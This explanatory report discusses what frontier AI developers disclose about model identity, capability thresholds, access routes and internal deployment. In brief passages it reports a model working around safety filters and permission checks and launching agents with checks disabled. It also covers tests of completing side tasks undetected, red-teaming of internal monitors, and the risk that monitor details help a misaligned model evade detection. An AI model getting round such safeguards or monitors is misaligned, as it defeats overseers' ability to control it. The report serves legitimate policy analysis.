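# Public Capability Identity for Frontier AI Models: What to Disclose When the Evidence Is Sealed

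## What developers publish about frontier models and why some evidence stays secret

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The companies that build them generally test new ones for dangerous abilities and publish an account of the results. The account usually includes a verdict on whether the model reaches a level of ability that would call for stronger protections. Outsiders often can't see the tests behind the verdict, because the developer withholds the questions, the model's answers or the experts' notes.

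A public capability identity, or "the disclosure" for short, is a structured public statement that would help readers judge a verdict on a model even when the evidence behind it is secret. The developer would state which model it means, how capable the model is, who can use it and under what conditions, what evidence supports each claim, and what the developer has held back. No adopted standard uses this name. The parts come from system cards, risk reports, laws and research proposals, where they already appear separately.

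In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. Its stated reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. To learn what those weaknesses were, a reader has to consult Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier. It lists few original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that take real expertise to catch.

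Anthropic reports that experts developed catastrophic scenarios with its model's help and scored that help from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search provides) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biology experts gave it a median score of 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. Anthropic says it holds its judgment "with some uncertainty". The conversations that the experts scored stay private because they are attempts to design weapons, so outside readers cannot tell whether a 2 should have been a 3.

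METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to Opus 5.5 over 10 business days before its release. It mainly studied whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not set out to verify any claim about Anthropic's thresholds, so this outside testing does not settle whether such claims are correct.

### From model cards to system cards

These documents developed from the model card, a short form that accompanies a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in a paper they posted in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. The *model card* glossary entry on the website AI Agent Rank compares it to a nutrition label and lists its usual headings, including intended use, evaluation data, training data, ethical considerations and caveats.

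As models grew more capable, developers added capability evaluations. These test whether a model can do a particular thing, which for frontier models is often something harmful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes such assessments as procedures for finding out whether a model could increase risks to public safety and security, for instance by making it easier to build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Developers use a safety framework to decide how to respond to the results. This is a policy that states in advance which abilities would count as dangerous and what protections each would require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and NVIDIA. In *Path to Astra*, a September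 2026 announcement, OpenAI applied its framework and concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some also issue risk reports, which cover every model the company has at a given date. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and risk reports on a separate schedule. The separate schedule matters because a company's most capable model may not be on sale. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Customers could not use that model, and a system card would have described it only once it was released, if it ever was.

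The cards have grown fast. Workroom Productions (2026), a software-testing practice, counted 6 pages of assessment and benchmarks in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The cards also cover more subjects. The contents list of the Mythos 5.1 card includes tests of whether the model can do side tasks without being detected, and interviews with the model about its own welfare. OpenAI has begun to treat its card as a document to be revised. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a set of web pages with a change log and a section on the company's internal use of the models.

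Longer system cards contain more evidence, but they make any single fact harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a safety overview on page 4, but its chapter on dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 such documents from nine developers, puts the Astra card at 28,000 words. It condenses each document into a trading card so that people can compare them. Anthropic takes a plainer approach and publishes a summary table for each model on its website. The table for Claude Opus 4.7 gives a description, a release date and six places where people can use the model, including Anthropic's own app and three cloud providers. For capabilities, it refers readers to section 8 of the system card.

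### How much developers disclose

The best long-running measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and several other universities started in 2023. They score companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether the company discloses a specific piece of information. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), covered 13 companies. Their average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with averages of 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14.

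Some of the drop from 58 must come from harder questions. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the indicators changed that year for the first time and that several became more demanding. But some of the drop also reflects less disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part, with the share of those contacted that agreed to submit a report on themselves falling from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The scores predate all the 2026 documents described above, so they can't show whether the very long cards have improved transparency.

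Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Companies publish many test results, but Wan and colleagues judged them of limited use to outsiders because the companies said too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests.

On that second finding, the index does not appear to consider why a developer withholds a test. One of its indicators is whether the developer releases the code and prompts outsiders need to rerun its risk tests. A company that withholds a bioweapons test because the questions are dangerous would apparently lose the same point as one that withholds a harmless test because publishing it is inconvenient. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list the question of when transparency is "genuinely at odds with other values" as open for research.

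### Why developers seal evidence

Sealed evidence is evidence that a developer withholds from the public. Developers withhold it to protect trade secrets, to avoid helping attackers, or to meet legal duties. Anthropic gave the first two reasons for the redactions in its 2025 pilot risk report. It removed text that could make misuse easier, and text containing trade secrets when it judged that publication would harm the company more than it would benefit the public. Anthropic gave the same two reasons in February 2026 for redactions in its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The contents list of the broader risk report it published that month includes an appendix titled only "[Appendix redacted]".

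Developers commonly treat training data as a trade secret. Anthropic describes the data behind Mythos 5.1 as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. This secrecy affects how far anyone can trust the test scores used to judge how dangerous a model is. If the test questions, or similar ones, were in the training data, the model may have memorized the answers instead of working them out. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

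Biology offers the clearest example of evidence that could help attackers. One test in the Mythos 5.1 card measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade the screening that gene-synthesis companies apply to orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic can publish that score safely, but publishing a passing design could help an attacker, even though Anthropic doubts that passing the test shows a design would work in a living cell.

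Developers cite legal duties less often when explaining why they keep evidence secret. The clearest example is the US law that restricts the release of information about nuclear weapons design. A company that used such information to test its model, with the government's help, could not lawfully publish the questions even if it thought them harmless.

A reader who finds a gap in a document can't tell which of these reasons explains it, or whether the missing material was simply weak. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that system cards now help make a model "publicly answerable" even when the evidence that mattered most to the decision stays private. The problem is worse for models that a company has not released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that these models need both strong protection from theft and more outside oversight, and these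 two aims are in tension.

### A registry as forerunner

One answer is to give the evidence to a government. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that each country keep a central database of frontier models, and that developers enter a model before deploying it to the public. An entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used to build it, a high-level description of its architecture, the security around it, its intended uses, and the methods and results of the developer's own evaluations. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year, but would not need a licence or have to meet any safety standard.

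Most precedents for a model registry come from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps registers of drugs and medical devices, and the European Union has one for chemicals. By 2024 there were also a few AI registries, including a New York City list of the algorithmic tools that city agencies use and a Chinese registry of algorithms that can sway public opinion. McKernon and colleagues thought none of these AI registries had enough detail to show a government what frontier models could do. To make developers comply, they proposed fines proportional to turnover and, more importantly, a rule that businesses may use only registered models.

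Under that rule, a business must be able to look up a model, so part of the registry has to be public. McKernon and colleagues therefore wanted a searchable list with a unique identifier for each model. They wanted most other information kept confidential, because an entry could contain trade secrets or hazardous techniques. The proposal is a forerunner of the disclosure because it makes a model's identity public while keeping the evidence closed. But the public would learn little from it beyond whether a model is registered. Developers could also group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable members. This would save paperwork but leave customers unsure whether an entry describes the version they are using.

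### The five fields and their readers

The disclosure moves more onto the public side. It has five fields:

- Identity: which model the developer means, down to the snapshot. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), whereas a product name may cover several versions.
- Capability class: the model's stated level of ability in a given domain, such as biology or hacking, usually in terms of a threshold in the developer's safety framework.
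- Access surface: all the routes by which people or software can use the model, with the safeguards and limits on each. Internal deployment, meaning use inside the company that built the model, belongs here too.
- Evidence status: a label on each claim, to show whether the evidence is public, whether outsiders have reviewed it in confidence, or whether only the developer has seen it.
- Held-back claims: findings that the developer has made but does not publish, or publishes only in a vaguer form.

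Customers are the most obvious readers of what developers publish. The AI Agent Rank glossary says that purchasing teams in health, finance, law and government now expect a model card before they buy, and that they need above all to know which version they are getting and what its limits are. Researchers want enough detail about the method to compare different developers' results. Governments without a frontier developer of their own have less access to sealed evidence than the US government does, and may have to rely on what is public. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, said that transparency was a major priority for policymakers in the EU, the UK, China, Canada and elsewhere.

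Journalists read these documents under time pressure, which affects what they report. Most coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious item was in section 4, where Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month lapse in the filters that should stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon. In the disclosure's terms, the lapse concerns the access surface, because one group of users had the model without a safeguard that applied to others.

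After Anthropic reported security incidents involving its models in the summer of 2026, Representative Greg Casar sent the company a list of questions, then a second letter about those it had not fully answered. Anthropic had said it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Casar's office asked what time period, which models and which types of evaluation that number covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

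## Identifying the model and who can use it

Casar wanted to know which models Anthropic's 141,006 test runs covered. Product names don't reliably identify models, because a developer can sell one set of weights under two names or replace the weights and keep the name. The developer may also run its safety tests on versions that no customer can use.

### One set of weights, two names

Anthropic sells its most powerful models in pairs. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with "identical model weights". Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. The newest pair works the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos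 5.2* (November 9, 2026) calls them "the same underlying model".

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so Anthropic can test one configuration and draw conclusions about the other. In June 2026 Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior, found a low level, and concluded that Fable 5's level "will be similar". That is reasonable for the weights, but Fable 5's users don't always get answers from them. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 redirects certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying models to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

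The name Mythos is also imprecise. In the introduction to the 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that Mythos relaxes "certain of" the safeguards. One verification program lets biologists use the model with the life-science safeguards relaxed, and another would "in the near future" let security researchers use it with the cyber safeguards relaxed. On the next page, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards at all. That description may refer to the version Anthropic tested, and the introduction to the version customers get, but readers have to guess. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a code-vulnerability scanner open to every Claude Enterprise customer, so some of the model's hacking ability reaches people outside the vetted group.

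Anthropic itself mixed up the names in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two days after publishing the card, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

### One name, several models

OpenAI often changes the model behind a name without changing the name. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a separate addendum for an October 29 update to Luna. GPT-6.1 Terra has a new name and number, but the page lists it as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for biology research, OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* promises approved organizations the latest models as they come out. If a scientist writes only "we used GPT-Rosalind" in a paper, readers can't tell which model that was.

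Safeguards can also change while a model's name stays the same. In the same June revision, Anthropic described a new version of the safeguard that applies when someone uses Fable 5 to develop frontier language models. The new version hands the request to an Opus model. Users also notice unexplained variation. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomics of disease-causing viruses. This is one person's informal experience, but a version number would not have helped them predict which questions Opus would answer.

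Safety tests also use versions of a model that are never sold. Anthropic tests snapshots taken at various points in training, along with a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and reports results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. One exception in the 5.1 card is a test of running online influence campaigns, in which the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Testing without safeguards is useful because it shows what the model could do if they failed, but the score doesn't describe a version that customers can use.

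SecureBio tests models for biological risks. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of the model, all built on one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) but with different safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biology filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra refuses such requests therefore depends on the variant, and anyone who quoted the early result after the November 17 release would have been describing a version that OpenAI had already replaced.

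### What an identity entry should contain

Academic papers show what happens when version details are missing. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large research catalogue for papers about language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 tested a model. For each paper they could score, they compared the model tested with the best public model at the time of testing, using the Epoch AI Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

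The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available. That gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 scorable papers that did state a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may be more careful in other ways, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily more accurate for the whole literature. Still, the 10.45-point estimate is less certain than the finding that most papers omit the date.

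Gringras and Salahshoor track three sources of the gap. Some researchers test an old model, some test a weaker member of a family when a stronger one is available (such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o), and others don't report the settings they used. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, state whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, so their readers would often miss these problems.

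Gringras and Salahshoor's remedy is VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting which version of a model researchers tested and how they elicited its abilities. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Medical research already has checklists for clinical trials and prediction models that involve AI, but none covers the most common kind of study, in which researchers give a named model some tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce VERSIO-AI and funders to make grants conditional on it. So far it is a candidate specification, and they opened it to public comment for 60 days. They concede that a paper on an old model isn't necessarily wrong, because a newer model might fail the same tasks too.

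VERSIO-AI asks researchers for details that often only the developer can supply. A researcher can't report a snapshot that the developer has never labelled. The identity part of the disclosure would therefore need five entries:

- Snapshot identifier: a unique label for one set of weights, which customers can also see when they use the model.
- Dates: when the developer fixed the snapshot, tested it and released it.
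- Model family: the series it belongs to, such as GPT-Rosalind.
- Relation to other models: whether it shares another model's weights, or the developer made it by training another model further or by distillation (training it on another model's outputs).
- Update rule: which changes require a new entry.

A model's relation to other models matters because developers reuse evidence. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by further training GPT-5.5 on the life sciences. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) omits most results outside biology because OpenAI considers the two models comparable there. It also relies on GPT-5.5's assessment for the risk that a model could speed up AI research. A reader who didn't know the parent model would not know where to look for that evidence.

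The simplest update rule would require a new identifier and entry whenever the weights change, and a dated amendment whenever the safeguards, tools or fallback model change. Under this rule, Fable and Mythos would share one identifier for their weights, and each set of safeguards would have its own label. Customers would still have to trust that the model answering them matches the label, unless the developer offered a cryptographic fingerprint or proof.

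### The routes to a model

The same weights can be more or less dangerous depending on how people reach them, so the developer would describe each route in the access surface separately.

| Route | Users | Tools | Safeguards | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Countries, age limits, free and paid plans | Built-in tools, such as web search | Standing instructions, filters and any fallback model | Effort settings and usage limits for each plan |
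| Developer interface | Who can open an account, and which cloud companies offer the model | Tools that customers can connect | Which of the app's protections are missing | Highest effort setting and rate limits |
| Vetted users | Admission criteria, and how many applicants were accepted or refused | Specialist software and databases | Which safeguards the developer relaxes, and how it monitors use | Limits for each organization |
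| Government | Types of agency and approved purposes | Whether agencies add their own data or equipment | Whether the developer or the agency monitors use | Whether the agency runs the model on its own computers |
| Company staff | Approximate number and seniority | Access to code, training systems and weights | Monitoring and human review | Share of the company's computing power |
| Downloadable weights | License terms | Anything users choose to add | Protections trained into the weights, and how easily users can remove them | Hardware needed, since the developer can't set a limit |

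The public app and the developer interface can differ even when both use the same snapshot. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its own website, claude.ai, because of safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text an app gives the model before a conversation. Businesses building on the developer interface can write their own system prompts, so a safety score from the website may not hold for their products. There can be many such products. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 is available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as from Anthropic.

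For vetted users, the decision to admit them can be the main safeguard. OpenAI calls its screening of GPT-Rosalind customers "trust-based access," which is also the title of a section in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026). OpenAI's card for the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, gives the terms for that version. OpenAI checked that each applicant had a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research, and control over who used the model. Applicants outside government also had to pass business verification and compliance screening. Approved organizations had to limit access to staff with a legitimate need and withdraw it when the need ended.

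In return, customers got a model that OpenAI had trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it would still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI looked for misuse through automated classifiers, account signals and, in some cases, specialist review, and could withdraw access. Unlike with its more widely available models, it did not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model produced them. The card is fairly informative about these terms, but it doesn't give the number of organizations OpenAI approved or turned down, which would help readers judge how strict the screening was.

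The terms of access can change faster than the model does. GPT-Rosalind was a limited research preview until September 2026, when OpenAI made it available to eligible organizations worldwide. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organizations with business agreements can apply, but buying a subscription doesn't by itself give access.

Government users had a separate way to access GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for approved work such as biodefense and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) extended access to US government partners and to vetted developers working on the same problems. A government can also restrict other users' access, as the Trump administration did when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved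 customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

Downloadable weights are the only form of access that a developer can't withdraw. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could stop offering the model on its own service, but people who had downloaded the weights could still run and modify them. If someone later discovered a dangerous ability, Moonshot could not add a filter to those copies. The disclosure for such a model should therefore report what it can do once users have removed its trained-in refusals. Open weights do make identification easier, because anyone with the files can check whether two copies are the same.

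A small test with an earlier model, Kimi K3, shows why readers need to consider the routes together. The researcher at bede.im and a colleague asked several models how saponin, a plant compound, helps remove human cells from clinical samples so that scientists can study the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The unmodified Kimi K3 answered, and the colleague, a molecular biologist, gave its best report 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. In this case, Opus 5.5's refusal did not keep the information from anyone, because models with public weights supplied it. The test used only one question and one grader, so it can't establish which models are best at biology.

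### More ability from the same weights

A developer can state the snapshot and the route correctly and still leave readers with the wrong idea of what the model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (June 2026) call improvements that don't come from a better base model "non-model gains" in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper concentrates on inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

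Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model answers, for example by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts and combine them. Goemans and colleagues cite one such technique that let a small Qwen model perform on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Similarly, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs on roughly ten times the computing budget of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, did better than that specialist model on tests of virology and of creating biological threats. The result isn't surprising, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically in those subjects, but it shows that the model with the strictest admission rules is not the most capable on every biological risk.

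Customers can often choose the budget. Gangwar reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a coding benchmark at the "XHigh" effort setting, and matched Opus 5.5's 45.5% at "High" for about half the cost. More effort doesn't always help. In its June corrections, Anthropic changed the reported setting for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark from "max" to "high". Developers should therefore report the effort setting with each score, and explain their choice if they report only one setting.

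Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, or software that coordinates several copies. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first such system to find a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to Goemans and colleagues. Outsiders can also build around a model, and after release they may find a better arrangement than the developer did. Once someone publishes that arrangement, anyone can copy it.

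Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developers and testers didn't have, such as classified data on software flaws or specialized military equipment. Developers can hardly estimate this gain because few people have such assets. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Asset gain is mainly a concern for the government route, where a public capability claim may not cover what an agency can do with the model.

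These gains also make test results hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, reviewed 22 model and system cards and found that companies reporting the same benchmark may use different effort settings, tools or subsets of the tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small omissions can add up, using nine test settings that each bring out 95% of a model's ability. If the effects are independent, the test shows 0.95 to the ninth power, or 63%, of what the model can do. At 90% each, the figure falls to 39%. They acknowledge that real settings interact and can compensate for one another.

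No developer can test every setup that customers might build. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than what the model can do. That would suit the disclosure well, because the developer could state the budget, tools and time it assumed, and readers could judge whether a real attacker might have more.

One objection is that the base model may remain the main limit on performance, in which case knowing the weights would tell readers most of what they need. Goemans and colleagues reply that they want to add to the governance of models, not replace it. Their examples support that modest position, but don't show how much of recent progress came from non-model gains. Continual learning may be a larger problem for the identity field. If a model's weights keep changing while people use it, a snapshot identifier would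 be out of date almost as soon as the developer issued it.

### Use inside the company

Staff may have the strongest version of a model, the fewest restrictions and the most computing power. Outsiders usually know less about staff access than about any other route. OpenAI gives only a brief account of it for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* mentions stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints among the steps the company took to secure internal development and use.

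*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) contains a much fuller list, with 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It covers any model that staff use for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems, whereas earlier definitions covered only models that outsiders couldn't use. The broader definition is better for this purpose because a publicly sold model may have far more access to sensitive systems inside the company than any customer would give it.

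A developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and where their abilities differ. It would report scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and the share of its internal inference compute used by models doing privileged tasks. Charnock and colleagues concede that this could alert competitors to a new model before release, and that rivals might feel pressure to speed up if they saw a company moving computing power to internal research. They suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, and publishing broad summaries instead of exact figures. Where even a summary would reveal too much, the information would go only to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. To limit the work, developers would rerun the benchmarks for major updates or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

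The usage questions cover the kinds of task the models do and how long they work without human direction, from seconds to days. Developers would also report the share of changes to their training systems that a human expert reviews. The answers could expose valuable working methods, or attract criticism if the models run with little supervision. Charnock and colleagues again propose that developers publish a summary and give the details to trusted outsiders. They admit that a regulator may still dislike what it learns, but argue that developers benefit from finding such problems early.

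For safety mitigations, developers would list the protections in place, describe how they had tried to defeat them, and report tests of how misaligned the models are and how easy they are to monitor. But an attacker or a misaligned model could use the details to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues think companies can usually safely describe the training that shapes a model's behavior, but should share details of the monitors and filters that catch violations only with trusted reviewers. Such reviews can help the company, as when METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

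The governance questions cover which uses the company forbids, what rules apply to staff, who has access, which worrying behaviors the company watches for, and how often it reviews all this. Charnock and colleagues worry that a duty to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely, and that a company might point to a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own. They propose confidential reviews and public summaries to address the first worry, but have no specific answer to the second.

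They recognize that companies may not accept all 15 questions, and would start with four:

- Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety mitigations apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

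Anthropic already provides part of the first answer for Mythos 5.1. It reports that its monitoring of internal use caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases in which the model started other agents with those checks disabled. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. To interpret that figure, a reader would need to know how much internal use Anthropic monitors.

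Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer a regular standalone report to a section in each system card, because a card might miss internal work unrelated to the release it covers. They leave the definition of "significant change" to future work, but mention a proposal to update the report whenever a change invalidates the company's published argument that its internal use is safe.

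The main weakness they acknowledge is that outsiders can't easily check the answers. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes them publish safety frameworks that regulators could later hold against them. That seems optimistic, since a written record deters a company only if someone is likely to discover that it was false. Their more convincing answer is METR's 2026 assessment of the risks from internal use, for which four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their strongest in-house models.

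## Stating how capable the model is

METR examined four companies' strongest in-house models, but most readers have to rely on what developers say about their models' abilities. A developer can describe those abilities without publishing its tests by giving a threshold class (such as "High" in biology), a score on a general index that combines many benchmarks, or the amount of computing power used in training. Only the threshold class refers to a particular danger, but it is also the hardest of the three to compare between companies.

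### Threshold classes

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, including the one for Claude Opus 5. A model reaches CB-1, the lower threshold, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain potentially catastrophic weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

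OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. In the version that METR quoted in December 2025, a model is rated High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", each of which is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody took precautions.

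The companies' thresholds for weapons differ in whom the model would help, what those people could do, and what testers should compare the model with.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What they could do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No baseline given |
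| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | Develop and use a novel weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | Recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, with only the AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
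| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or leave the model and its equipment to make a regulated or novel one unaided | No baseline given |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm, on a severe scale, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | No generative AI |

Because of these differences, the same model can reach one developer's level but not another's. If a model connected to laboratory equipment could make a known, regulated pathogen without human help, it would be Critical under OpenAI's wording. It would not reach CB-2 on that evidence, because CB-2 covers only novel weapons. A model that helped only with nuclear weapons could reach Google DeepMind's level and none of the others in the table. Google DeepMind's level also refers to expected harm, which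 depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, and no test of a model can measure that number.

Companies can use the same word for different levels of capability. Microsoft's High level includes meaningful help for a PhD-level expert developing a novel weapon, whereas OpenAI lists novel threats only under Critical. A table converting one company's classes into another's would therefore mislead people, so the disclosure should quote the threshold itself.

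The old baselines let small improvements accumulate across releases. If developers instead compared each new model with the best ones already on sale, every release could look like a small step, and none might ever reach the threshold.

Developers also reword their thresholds. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording concerns replacing world-leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic presented this as a clarification and not a change of substance. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the update "revises" the threshold to track the threat better. A model that saved an expert team a great deal of work without replacing a leading specialist might have met only the old wording.

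Most of these definitions also depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a test in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack with and without a model, to measure how much the model raises their success rate. If the rate rose from 10% to 20%, the developer would have to judge whether that was "significant" help, unless it had chosen a figure beforehand. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks. Benchmark scores are easier to check, but they measure the ability to cause harm only indirectly.

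### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A general index avoids vague wording by giving each model a number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) introduced the method behind one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Gringras and Salahshoor used the index to compare the models in research papers with the best available.

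Each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, a, which controls how quickly scores rise with ability. If P is the model's expected score, its odds of success are P divided by 1 − P. The method assumes that the logarithm of those odds rises in a straight line with the gap between ability and difficulty:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(C − D)

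Solving for P gives the logistic function in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%.

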